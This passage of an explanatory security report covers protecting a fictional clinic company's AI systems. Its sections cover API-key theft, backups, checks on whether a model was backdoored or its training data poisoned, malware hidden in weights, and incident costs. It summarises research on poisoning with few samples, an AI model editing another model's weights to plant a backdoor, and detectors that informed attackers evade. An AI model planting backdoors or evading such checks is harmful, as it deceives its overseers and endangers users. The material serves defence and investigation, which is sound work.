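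**Spending caps** limit the damage from a stolen AI key. Larkfield has to set them with each provider, because a thief with the key can bypass the gateway. Budget alerts by email don't stop the spending until somebody acts, and billing figures can arrive hours late. It is better to lower the account's tokens-per-minute limit and switch off the regions and models that Larkfield doesn't need. In Sysdig's example, going from four regions to one cuts the worst case to $11,520 a day, and then lowering the limit to 50,000 tokens a minute cuts it to $1,152.

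A low cap also has a drawback, because a thief can use up the whole allowance and leave the clinics without drafts. Larkfield could give its live service a separate account from the one its engineers use for experiments, so that a key leaked from a test server would not interrupt the service.

**Unusual use** is easier to recognise on a system with a narrow purpose. Larkfield's clinics close at night, so heavy traffic to a model at three in the morning is worth investigating, as is any request from a region the company doesn't use. Comparing GPU activity with the list of scheduled jobs is more reliable than setting an alarm for very high load, which a miner running at 60% would never trigger. On the servers, Clark recommends an alert whenever an application tries to use the Docker socket or start a container with full privileges. He also suggests watching for a sudden increase in files ending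 in ".locked", which ENCFORGE adds to file names, but these appear only after encryption has begun.

JADEPUFFER went from its first script to the encryption command in less than six minutes. If an alert only sends a message to an engineer, the engineer will probably read it too late. Larkfield should let the most reliable alerts disconnect a server automatically, and accept that a false alarm will occasionally leave staff without drafts for an hour. If encryption has already started on a virtual machine, pausing the machine stops the damage, and saving its memory may preserve the encryption key.

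### Keeping copies and practising with them

Backups need to be somewhere the intruder cannot reach. The file store that JADEPUFFER opened with a default password held backups alongside the machine-learning files, and ENCFORGE's code includes commands for deleting the recovery copies that Windows keeps. A disconnected disk and a cloud copy that nobody can change or delete before a set date are both safe from these attacks, as long as the cloud copy belongs to a separate account whose credentials are not on any AI server.

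| What to copy | When | What the copy saves |
|---|---|---|
| Finished weights, with their settings and chat template | After each fine-tuning | The cost of training again |
| The public base model | Once for each version in use | Trouble if the publisher withdraws or changes it |
| Checkpoints from training in progress | Every few hours | All but the last few hours of work |
| Training data, and the code that prepared it | Whenever they change | The ability to retrain at all |
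| Search indexes | If rebuilding them would take too long | Time, since the original documents can produce a new index |

A checkpoint for resuming training has to include both the weights and the running totals that the training software uses to adjust them. Without those totals, the run may not continue smoothly. Larkfield should also record a checksum for every file and store the list separately, so that it can later confirm that a copy has not changed. The copies of patients' messages need their own encryption, with a key that is not kept on the servers being backed up.

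Larkfield will not know whether its backups work until it has restored one. Perhaps twice a year, an engineer could try to get the drafting service running on an empty machine using only the backup copies. This may reveal that something small is missing, such as a settings file, the exact version of a package or the password to the backup account. The engineer can then check that the right weights and settings are loaded by sending the restored model a fixed set of messages and comparing its answers with ones saved earlier.

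The engineer should time the whole exercise, including copying data and rebuilding indexes. If it takes two days, the clinics need a plan for answering patients by hand for that long. In a real attack, the team also has to close the original security hole before reconnecting anything, since JADEPUFFER used the same hole to return to the same server.

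## Finding out whether a model or its training data was altered

After a break-in, Larkfield can wipe its servers, replace its keys and reconnect the clinics without knowing whether the intruder changed the model. An altered model is harder to notice than an encrypted file because it may load normally and draft sensible replies until a patient's message contains a phrase the intruder chose.

The idea of a backdoor in a neural network goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). *BadNets* showed that a contractor hired to train a network could return one that did very well on the customer's own tests but misbehaved on inputs the contractor had chosen. The first example was a network that reads handwritten digits. An intruder in Larkfield's systems could try to plant the same kind of backdoor.

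### Three ways to change a model

An intruder can edit the training data, edit the saved weights, or change the weights while software is loading them.

| What the intruder changes | Access needed | When the model changes | Does the weights file change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Write access to the data store, or to a source that feeds it | At the next training run | Yes, but so it does after any training |
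| Saved weights | Write access to the checkpoint | When a server next loads the file | Yes |
| Loading code | Control of a script, package or server that loads the model | Every time the model loads | No |

An attacker who poisons training data doesn't need access to the model, but has to wait for Larkfield to train on the data. Editing a checkpoint takes effect sooner and requires no training data. An attacker can also alter the model as it loads, using code like that in a malicious pickle file or custom script. This changes the model's weights in memory but leaves the file on disk unchanged.

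Geller (2026) reports in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* that a single compromised hardware component could also let attackers change a model's weights. Larkfield should probably investigate this only if it finds signs of tampering below the operating system.

### How much effort an attack takes

Poisoning a large model takes much less data than researchers used to assume. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments by a team mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The team trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary writing, a trigger phrase and then several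 hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity, roughly how unpredictable a text is, by more than 50. Successful attacks raised it by more than 200. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

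A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is a nuisance, but a thief would want one that does something more useful. The team also did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, a backdoor that switched the model's language to German slowly faded as the model trained on clean text. How fast it faded depended on how the team had planted it.

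The same study also tested fine-tuning, the only kind of training Larkfield does. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Larkfield's six years of genuine messages would therefore give it little protection against a few hundred doctored ones.

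Adding clean data can strengthen a poisoning attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on those lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists written for other users to the training data, the fine-tuned model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't.

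Their explanation is that the poisoned examples always combine the number task with the name, so the model could connect German with either. Training on them alone favours the task, which does not come up in ordinary conversation, so the German never appears. The clean examples show the task without German, and this leaves the name as the explanation. A simple formula puts the strength of the backdoor at

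L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

where p is the number of poisoned examples, n the number of clean ones, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists connecting the behaviour with the task and with the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give 3%, and adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists gives 76%.

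This could mislead an investigator. If Larkfield trained a test model on only the suspicious records and saw nothing wrong, those records could still have created a backdoor in a model trained on the full archive, which contains thousands of similar genuine messages. The finding comes from small models, and nearly all the language-model experiments trained a small add-on instead of all the weights. The effect also disappeared in the German experiment when Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean number lists with general instructions. Earlier studies found that clean data weakened poisoning or made little difference, so nobody yet knows how often clean data helps an attacker. A test of suspicious records should include the data that originally surrounded them.

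Editing saved weights used to take specialist skill. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) gave a general-purpose AI model another model's weights and a plain-language description of the backdoor they wanted. The editing model could not run the target model, calculate how to train it or see any task data. GPT-6 Astra changed 119,300 (0.02%) of the roughly 494 million weights in a small language model that sorted news articles. When the word "flag" was added to a test article, the altered model always labelled the article as sports, while its accuracy on normal articles went from 94.79% to 94.50%. Changing six numbers was enough to plant a backdoor in a much smaller network that reads digits.

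All five editing models in the study succeeded on the digit-reading network, but only GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three networks. Choosing one of four labels is also simpler than inserting a payment link into a fluent reply. Still, an intruder with write access to Larkfield's checkpoint could now ask an AI model to attempt the edit.

### Have criminals altered anyone's model?

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of criminals breaking into an organisation and planting a backdoor in its model. The most thorough statement comes from IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder, which ran a programme on model backdoors for several years. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) wrote in January that hidden triggers were "not currently being seen in the wild". Most public examples were academic demonstrations or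 fairly crude attempts, and the programme's detectors had found no coordinated attack among models from public repositories.

The closest real cases are of a different kind. Spammers have gradually shifted what Gmail's filter treats as spam, and an intern at ByteDance allegedly sabotaged model training. NCSC-NZ repeats the official warning that attackers are already poisoning training data, but that warning may refer to manipulation like the spammers'.

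The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that tampering is rare, since a good backdoor goes unnoticed. But criminals have easier ways to make money from a break-in, so unless something points to tampering, Larkfield can reasonably think it unlikely. It should still run the checks that take only hours, since they could rule out most of the possibilities.

### Compare fingerprints with trusted copies

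The first check is to compare cryptographic hashes, which are checksums that an attacker cannot realistically forge. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash. If Larkfield has the separate list of checksums it should keep with its backups, it can easily detect even a six-number edit that no test would notice. For a public base model, the publisher's hashes can be used for the comparison.

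An engineer should calculate the hashes on a clean machine from a copy of the disk, because malware on the server could report false ones. The comparison has to include the settings, chat template, loading scripts, software packages and container image as well as the weights, because someone may be changing the weights as they load even if the stored copy matches. The engineer should then restart the service from the checked files on a rebuilt server, since a matching file on disk does not show what the old server had in memory.

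A mismatch can also be innocent, because converting a model to another format or compressing its weights changes the hash. Larkfield can repeat the conversion from a trusted copy and compare the results, although some conversion tools don't produce an identical file each time. The date on a file is poor evidence because an intruder who can edit the file can usually reset the date.

A matching hash cannot reveal poisoned data that the model learned from before somebody recorded the hash.

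Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published after the July break-in, says the company found "no evidence of tampering" with public models and datasets, and that its container images and published packages were "verified clean". For the models and datasets, the company says only that it found no sign of changes, while for the images and packages it says it checked them and found them clean. Larkfield should keep the same distinction in its own incident record and list what it compared and which copies it used for the comparison.

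### Trace who could write to the data

The next step is to list every account, key and automated job that could change the training data, then mark the ones an intruder could have used, starting with the infected machines' credentials. Larkfield should also include outside sources that feed the archive, because an intruder who controls one could change the data without access to the archive itself.

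The dates matter as much as the permissions, because data altered after the last training run cannot have affected the current model, though it could affect the next one. Larkfield therefore needs a timeline showing when each key was stolen, when each training run started and ended, and when every change to the data occurred.

(Training data can also cause the break-in. The intruder at Hugging Face got in through a malicious dataset that ran code on the machine processing it, so an investigator should open suspicious data only in isolation.)

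### Nine days missing from the log

Suppose an intruder stole a storage key on 4 March, and Larkfield discovered the theft on 2 April. The key allowed changes to the message archive but not to the folder of finished models. Larkfield fine-tuned its current model between 16 and 18 March and saved the hashes in a separate account on the 18th. All the files still match their hashes, including the base model and the loading code. But the archive's access log is empty from 6 to 14 March.

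The matching hashes show that nobody has edited the weights since 18 March. The model may still have been trained on altered data, because training began after the gap. Any record the intruder altered on 9 March would have influenced the weights before Larkfield hashed them. If training had finished on 1 March, Larkfield could have kept the model and checked the archive before using it again.

Larkfield should find out why the log stopped. Its cloud provider may have a separate record of changes to the logging settings. If the intruder switched logging off, they probably did it to hide something. An expired setting would be less suspicious, but the intruder could have made changes just as easily during an accidental gap.

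The log from 15 March onwards is more useful because it is complete and the stolen key could not edit it. It shows no changes to old records, so the archive still contains what the model learned from, and Larkfield can check those records directly. Larkfield can compare them with a backup from 1 March, before the theft, and any record in both copies should be identical. For messages that arrived between 1 March and the start of training, it can use the clinics' mail system, which has its own copy that the stolen key could not reach.

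If everything matches, Larkfield can keep the model. It has accounted for the nine days using copies the intruder could not alter, which is much better evidence than a test of the model's behaviour.

Suppose instead that 300 staff answers in the archive differ from the ones the clinics sent. That is less than 0.1% of the 400,000 records, but Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents in a far larger collection to poison a model. Their experiment was too different from Larkfield's case for 250 to serve as a safe limit, so even 100 altered answers shouldn't be assumed harmless. Larkfield should save the 300 altered answers as evidence, withdraw the model and check the answers for a pattern. If they all add the same link after the word "invoice", the team knows which trigger to test and can search every reply sent since 18 March for the link.

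If Larkfield had neither the backup nor an independent copy of the messages, it would have to leave out every record the intruder could have changed. If that meant the whole archive, it could go back to a model trained before 4 March, or to the public base model, and start collecting data again.

### What tests and detectors can establish

A behavioural test can prove that a model has a problem, but a model that passes may still have one. Larkfield should run its saved set of messages, plus phrases from any altered records, through the suspect model and an earlier trusted one, and look closely at differences involving payments, links, medicines and personal details. An unchanged score on ordinary messages is weak evidence that the model is safe. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), backdoors in simple classifiers worked almost every time, while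 performance on clean data often held up. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) found the same in agents that browse websites and use tools. Off-the-shelf safety filters did not help in that study, because they rejected harmless and poisoned training examples at similar rates.

Testers may not have to guess a trigger exactly. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that part of a trigger often activates the backdoor, and that in some models a single token was enough. But similar phrases rarely activated the backdoors that Souly's team planted, so trying approximate triggers is worthwhile, but getting no reaction is only weak evidence that the model is clean.

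Microsoft's scanner searches for a backdoor's trigger. It prompts a model with the markers from its chat template, which can make the model repeat pieces of its training data. Backdoored models tend to repeat the poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner then ranks phrases from this output by how much of the model's attention they draw and how far they reduce the variety of its answers. The scanner needs the model's files, so Larkfield could use it on its own model but not on the two commercial ones.

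According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. With only 13 clean models, the result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 20%. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger in most of six models trained to write insecure code, whose output varies.

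A backdoor that always inserts the same payment link is close to the kind the scanner detects best. If Larkfield put the chance of such a backdoor at 10%, a clean scan would lower it to between 1% and 2%, assuming the scanner did as well as in the published test. It might do much worse. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise, that a model will output some of its poisoned training data when it generates text freely, on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor.

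Other detectors examine the weights without running the model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) recovered part of the trigger from all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small language models. The method recovered no part of the trigger from 16 backdoors when the attacker kept the backdoor's training out of the part of the model it examines and filled that part with other changes, even though the backdoors still worked.

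That second result matters more for an investigation, because a capable intruder can read the same papers. A 2025 review of 183 backdoor defences (also called *SoK*, but unrelated to the survey of agent skills) found that researchers almost never test a defence against attackers who know about it, and seldom report the resources it needs to run. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that detectors built for one kind of backdoor may fail on another.

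An alarm doesn't prove an attack either. The TrojAI researchers found that models often develop trigger-like weaknesses on their own, for example by learning to associate cows with grass. A scanner might flag such a weakness in a model that nobody has tampered with. Larkfield would have a flaw worth fixing, but would need the file and access records to tell whether an intruder caused it.

### Keep, restore or retrain

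| What Larkfield finds | What to do with the model |
|---|---|
| All files match, and independent copies confirm the training data | Keep it |
| The weights match, but someone altered the loading code | Keep the weights and rebuild the server from clean software |
| The weights do not match, and a trusted copy exists | Restore that copy |
| Altered records went into training | Restore an older model for now, and retrain on checked data |
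| Nobody can establish what went into training | Retrain without the doubtful records, or use an older model |
| Tests find a backdoor whose origin is unknown | Withdraw the model, and check the base model before retraining |

Restoring from a backup is usually the quickest repair, but the backup has to be older than the tampering. A backup made last week may contain a backdoor added last month. The cutoff is the date the intruder first gained access, which can be weeks before anyone noticed.

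Retraining should start from a verified base model, because continuing to train the suspect one may leave the backdoor in place. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, and describe research in which backdoors survived standard safety training. Some of that training made the models better at recognising their triggers. The fine-tuning survey tested two removal methods on a backdoor planted in the part of a model that turns tokens into numbers, and neither removed it reliably. Where one method seemed to work, it may simply have made the whole model worse.

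A company that cannot afford to retrain would be safer restricting what the suspect model can do than attempting removal, even though removal sometimes works in the laboratory. Larkfield could keep using the model for drafts that staff read before sending, with ordinary software checking for unfamiliar links, but should not let it control an agent that sends replies without review. Retraining a small fine-tuned model may in any case cost less than a long investigation into whether the old one is safe.

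### Malware stored in the weights

An attacker may alter a model's weights file for reasons unrelated to the model's behaviour. Attackers can hide an ordinary malicious program in the weights, as they might in a photograph. A model has billions of weights, and changing the last digits of each has almost no effect on its answers. *EvilModel* (2021) showed that these digits can hold large pieces of malware.

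MaleficNet, a later method, spreads the hidden program thinly across the weights and adds error correction. SRI's *A new security threat to AI models* reports that infected models performed as well or nearly as well as before, and that the malware scanners the researchers tried found nothing. According to *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (2026), the hidden program is more likely to survive fine-tuning and the removal of unneeded weights. The same paper describes another method, which stores the program in the order of a model's parts without changing the model's calculations.

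Because the hidden program needs other code to extract and run it, the investigation should concentrate on loading scripts, packages and startup files. Behavioural tests and backdoor detectors are unsuitable because the model has not learned to do anything harmful. Comparing hashes will reveal the change if it happened after Larkfield recorded the originals, and restoring the trusted file removes the hidden program.

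If the publisher's own copy contained the malware, the hash would match and Larkfield would need another approach. Researchers have proposed reordering the neurons within each layer and adjusting the connections accordingly. The model still gives the same answers, but code that reads the hidden program from its original positions can no longer recover it. Reordering would not remove a backdoor, because a backdoor is part of the model's learned behaviour, which stays the same.

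## Working out what an incident cost

Once Larkfield has repaired its systems, its managers will want to know what the incident cost, and an insurer or a court may ask for proof. The loss is the difference between the company's finances after the incident and what they would have been without it. It therefore includes income lost because of the incident, but not salaries Larkfield would have paid anyway.

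### Eight kinds of loss and how to prove them

| Loss | What it includes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation and credential replacement | Outside investigators, overtime, replacing keys | Invoices, timesheets, the list of replaced credentials |
| Stolen computing | AI usage and machine time that the intruder ran up | Provider's usage records for each key, less normal use and refunds |
| Rebuilding models and data | Extra GPU rental and engineering, collecting or labelling data again | Logs of the original training, invoices for the new runs |
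| Interruption | Income lost during the outage, less costs saved, plus the extra cost of working by hand | Outage times, accounts for comparable periods |
| Exposed data and trade secrets | Notifying people, credit monitoring, the lost advantage of a copied model | Records of what left the network, number of people affected, lost sales |
| Lost customers | Profit from customers who left because of the incident | Cancellations compared with a normal year, customers' stated reasons |
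| Harm from altered outputs | Finding and correcting bad replies, refunds | Saved replies, compared with those of a trusted model |
| Legal costs | Lawyers, fines, settlements | Bills, official orders, signed agreements |

Larkfield should start recording these costs on the first day. Few engineers can remember months later how many hours they spent replacing keys, and an insurer has little reason to accept a guess.

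Stolen AI usage is fairly easy to measure at Larkfield because every legitimate request goes through the gateway. Usage that appears on a provider's bill but not in the gateway's log was probably stolen, as long as the intruder could not edit the log.

A copied model is much harder to value. The owner still has the original, so the cost of rebuilding it is a poor measure of the loss, which is the advantage of being the only one with the model. To prove that loss, the owner would need evidence of sales that went to a competitor using the copy, or of the fee a buyer would have paid for a licence. FM magazine's *Data breach costs climb as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) reports that attackers stole or compromised intellectual property in 32% of the breaches in IBM's latest study. The study puts the cost at $196 per record, but a per-record figure is little help when the stolen model is a single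 file.

The cost of altered outputs depends on how many replies the model sent before anyone noticed. It also includes the time staff spend comparing those replies with a trusted model's, which takes judgement because even an uncompromised model may word the same answer in several ways.

### Counting the same loss twice

The cost of retraining overlaps with the cost of the interruption, which is easy to miss when adding them up. Suppose four staff engineers spend six weeks retraining a model while customers cannot use it. The company calculates the cost of the interruption as the income it lost, less the costs it saved. Part of that income would have paid the engineers' salaries, so adding the salaries as a rebuilding cost counts them twice. Their time belongs in the total only if the company paid extra for it, or can show what they would otherwise have earned for the business.

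A company that rents GPUs by the month pays the same bill whether it uses them to retrain a lost model or to do other work. If retraining delays other work, the company's loss is whatever that work would have brought in.

A company would overstate its loss if it claimed both the value of the old model and the cost of replacing it, because a working replacement gives the company its model back. The interruption lasts until the replacement works, so a slow rebuild makes the interruption more expensive, and paying more to finish sooner can reduce the total loss.

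If a customer cancels during a six-week outage, the interruption figure already includes that customer's fees for those weeks, so the figure for lost customers should start on the day the service returns. IBM's study puts both losses in one category, "lost business". Infosecurity Magazine's *The Average Cost of a Data Breach Rises to $5 Million* (2026) describes this category as sales missed during the incident and customers who leave later because they have lost trust. An organisation that uses IBM's category should not add a separate amount for interruption.

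If Larkfield repays a patient who used a fake payment link, and the repayment is part of a settlement, it should be counted only once. Security improvements are usually not a loss. Rebuilding the old gateway is a cost of the incident, but replacing it with a better one is an investment that Larkfield could have made earlier.

### What Sysdig's estimate covers

The security press has repeated Clark's estimate that rebuilding a company's fine-tuned model costs $75,000 to $500,000. The estimate covers GPU rental at current cloud rates for several training runs, plus the time engineers spend designing, managing and checking those runs. Clark considers the hardware for a single run fairly cheap. The expense comes from the number of experiments needed to get a usable model, and from the people who run them. He says the cost depends mainly on the size of the model and the complexity of the company's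 own training data.

Clark does not itemise the estimate, so outsiders cannot check how many runs, GPUs or engineers it assumes. Sysdig also sells cloud security, and making a lost model look expensive helps it sell that. Clark's opening paragraph gives the cost as "upwards of $500,000", which treats the top of his range as a minimum. *Security Experts Discuss the Evolution of JADEPUFFER* (Alger, 2026) repeats the figures without a second source, so the press coverage does not confirm them.

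The estimate leaves out interruption and seems to leave out the cost of replacing lost training data, which Clark treats as a further problem to solve before retraining. He points out that the price is per model and that one attack can encrypt several variants on the same storage. Multiplying the estimate by the number of variants would probably overstate the total, because variants often share data and the engineers would not have to repeat every experiment.

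The range does not apply to frontier models, the most capable ones, because their developers train them from scratch. A company with a fine-tuned model can download its base model again, but a frontier developer would have to recreate the base model too. At about $3 per GPU-hour, $500,000 pays for roughly 167,000 GPU-hours, which a developer training on 100,000 GPUs would use in less than two hours.

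The range is probably too high for Larkfield. If its model has eight billion weights and its 400,000 records average 500 tokens each, then by a rough calculation fine-tuning would take 20 to 50 GPU-hours and cost at most $150. Nearly all of the rebuilding cost would be staff time.

### A worked example

Brennick, a larger fictional company, sells hospitals a model for summarising medical records. Ransomware encrypts the model and Brennick has no backup, but the training data survives on another system. To get the same quality again, Brennick needs four training runs, each lasting 21 days on 64 GPUs.

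One run takes 21 × 24 × 64 = 32,256 GPU-hours, so four take 129,024. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, they cost $322,560. Brennick also hires four contractors for six weeks at $4,500 a week each, which adds $108,000. The rebuild costs $430,560 in total, towards the top of Clark's range.

Most companies that need GPUs at short notice now have to pay more than that price. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) put the price of Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, at $2.35 an hour in March 2026, but only on a one-year contract. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives mid-October prices of $2.74 for completed rentals and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) has the newest figure, $2.95 on 28 November.

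Individual providers can charge much more. Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* lists the H100 at $4.50 an hour on demand. TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* gives the price before October as $3.85. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) gives Amazon's price as $5.97 for capacity that customers reserve and prepay.

At $2.95 an hour the four runs cost $380,621, and at Nebius's list price they cost $580,608. With the contractors, the rebuild comes to about $489,000 or $689,000, so the choice of provider alone can raise the total well above Clark's maximum. Brennick should claim what it paid and keep quotes from other providers to show the price was reasonable. The rest of the example uses $2.95.

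Running the four jobs one after another would take 84 days. Brennick runs them in pairs on 128 GPUs, which uses the same number of GPU-hours but takes 42 days. The engineers can still apply what they learn from the first pair to the second. Cleaning the servers takes three days before training can start, so the service is down for 45 days.

The other loss figures are assumptions. The outage costs Brennick $6,000 a day in income and saves $1,000 a day in running costs, for a net loss of $5,000 a day. The intruder also stole an AI provider key and ran up $12,000 in charges, about a weekend's use at a tenth of Sysdig's worst-case rate for LLMjacking.

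**With a ten-day-old backup**, Brennick restores the model and has the service running again after three days. The company trains its model continuously on new records, so it has lost ten days of training. Repeating that training takes 15,360 GPU-hours, and the four contractors stay for two weeks.

**If the training data is lost too**, and nothing is backed up, the contractors first spend eight weeks collecting and cleaning the records again. Brennick also pays specialists $8 per example to check 20,000 examples. Training cannot start until this work is finished, so the outage lasts 101 days.

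| | No backup | Ten-day-old backup | No backup, data also lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU rental | $380,621 | $45,312 | $380,621 |
| Contractors for retraining | $108,000 | $36,000 | $108,000 |
| Replacing the training data | $0 | $0 | $304,000 |
| Stolen AI usage | $12,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Interruption | $225,000 | $15,000 | $505,000 |
| **Total** | **$725,621** | **$108,312** | **$1,309,621** |
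| Total at $2.50 per GPU-hour | $667,560 | $101,400 | $1,251,560 |

The backup reduces the loss by 85%, provided the intruder had not already tampered with it. If Brennick had made the backup after the model was finished, the only losses would be from the short outage and the stolen usage.

The length of the outage matters more than the exact price of a GPU. Raising the price from $2.50 to $2.95 would add about $58,000 to the loss without a backup, but running the four jobs one at a time would add $210,000. Brennick might also be able to serve some hospitals with the public base model while it retrains its own. An insurer or court may refuse to compensate the company for days of interruption it could have avoided.

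These totals leave out investigation, exposed data, lost customers and legal costs. Any of these could cost more than the rebuild if the intruder copied the hospitals' records before encrypting the model.

### IBM's breach-cost survey

The best-known figures for the cost of a breach come from IBM's annual study. In 2026 the global average was $4.99 million, up 12% in a year. According to Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026), the Ponemon Institute, a research company, conducted 3,558 interviews about breaches at 602 organisations between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM paid for the research, analysed it and sells the kind of products that the findings favour.

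IBM's study also gives average costs for different attacks on AI. Model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs private training data by querying a model, was the most expensive at $6.07 million. Prompt injection cost $5.89 million. Malicious models, the category closest to the fake Privacy Filter, cost $4.94 million, slightly less than the average for all breaches.

The averages for AI incidents come from few cases. About 21% of the organisations, or 126, reported an incident involving an AI model or application. The two most common types each made up 27% of these, or about 34 incidents. The average for any one type therefore covers at most about 34 organisations, and the average for model inversion probably covers fewer.

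A separate IBM figure of about $6 million covers attacks in which criminals used AI, whether or not they were attacking an AI system. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* (2026) wrongly gives it as the average for all breaches.

For IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), interviewees marked a position on a number line for each type of cost instead of supplying financial accounts. The researchers then added up four categories: detecting the breach, notifying people, dealing with the aftermath, and lost business. None of these obviously covers retraining a model or paying for a thief's AI usage, so the averages may miss much of what Brennick lost. The 2025 study also covered only breaches that exposed between 2,960 and 113,620 records.

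IBM acknowledges weaknesses in its sample. The researchers did not select it scientifically, so a margin of error cannot be calculated for the averages. They believe it contains too many organisations with mature security programmes. They also did not check whether organisations that declined to take part had different costs.

The figure for health care may be based on too few organisations for Larkfield to rely on it. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) puts the cost of a health care breach at $6.64 million, the highest of any industry but down 10.5% in a year. Hospitals and clinics made up only 2% of the 2025 sample, or about 12 organisations. If the 2026 sample was similar, the whole fall could be due to a few different hospitals being included.

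### Insurance claims and company filings

Claims data gives much lower figures for smaller companies. NetDiligence (2025) analysed 10,402 cyber insurance claims from incidents between 2020 and 2024. About 98% came from companies with less than $2 billion in annual revenue. Carrier Management (2025) reports that an incident cost these companies an average of $264,000, compared with $10.3 million for larger ones.

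In NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study 2025 Report* (2025), only 66 of the smaller companies' 8,936 claims, or 0.7%, cost $5 million or more, so an incident that cost IBM's global average of $4.99 million would be among the most expensive 1% or so. For Larkfield, $264,000 is a more realistic starting point, and even that may be high, because these companies had average revenue of $108 million.

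The two sources differ partly because they cover different incidents. NetDiligence includes any claim that cost at least $1,000, but IBM leaves out small breaches. Claims data also omit uninsured companies and tend to understate losses that the policy excludes, such as customers who leave a year later, because an insurer has little reason to record them. Payouts understate the cost even more. According to MLT Aikins, a Canadian law firm, insurers paid only 32% of the total cost of the incidents NetDiligence studied.

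The claims data supports the emphasis on outages in Brennick's case. MLT Aikins reports that incidents with business interruption cost over 650% more on average than those without it. The outage doesn't account for all of the difference, since an attack serious enough to stop a business is probably also more expensive to investigate.

Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the average US claim at the insurer Chubb by companies with at least $1 billion in revenue doubled from $2.2 million in 2024 to $4.4 million in 2025. Chubb attributes the increase partly to business interruption and partly to lawsuits over data and privacy. The figures cover only one insurer's customers, and a few very large claims can change the average substantially.

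Filings by public companies are useful because their figures come from real accounts, and auditors check the annual ones. MGM Resorts, the US casino company, told investors in October 2023 that a cyberattack had reduced its operating earnings by about $100 million. It had spent less than $10 million on consultants, lawyers and other advisers in the quarter of the attack. The attack did not involve AI, but the filing shows that business interruption can cost far more than the response.

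Filings are less useful for pricing a lost model. Only listed companies make them, mostly for incidents large enough to matter to investors, and the first estimates often change. A company doesn't have to give a separate figure for its AI systems. If it recorded its training costs as research spending when it paid them, it has no asset in its accounts to write off when the model is lost. The cost of retraining may then be included in the next year's research budget without being listed separately.

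Nobody seems to have published an organisation's itemised bill for rebuilding a model after an attack, though one would be better evidence than any of these sources.

### No count of incidents

To decide how much to spend on prevention, Brennick needs to know how likely an incident is as well as what it would cost. If the chance of losing its model without a backup is 1% a year, the expected loss is about $7,300 a year. At 10%, it is about $73,000. A defence that always worked and cost $30,000 a year would save money at 10% but not at 1%.

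No public data shows which is closer to the truth. IBM's finding that 21% of organisations had an AI incident cannot settle it, because every organisation in the study had suffered a breach. A proper rate would divide the number of organisations that had an AI incident in a given year by the number running AI systems. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) gives a similar rate, claims per 100 policies, but for cyber claims in general. Insurers could probably calculate one for AI if they recorded whether each claim involved a model, its training data or an AI provider key. It would still miss thefts and altered models that the victims never noticed.

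Brennick can avoid the problem for some decisions by working out how likely an attack would have to be for a defence to pay for itself. In the example, the ten-day-old backup saves about $617,000. If backups cost $1,000 a year, they are worth having if the annual chance of such an attack is above roughly one in 600.

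## Meeting legal duties to secure systems and report incidents

A company may have only 24 hours to report an incident, long before it can work out what the incident cost. The deadline depends on where the company operates, what it sells and what the intruder accessed. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules for ordinary software and personal data, so they cover the theft of a database well, but nearly all of them can fail to cover an attack that secretly alters an AI model.

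### Security duties before an incident

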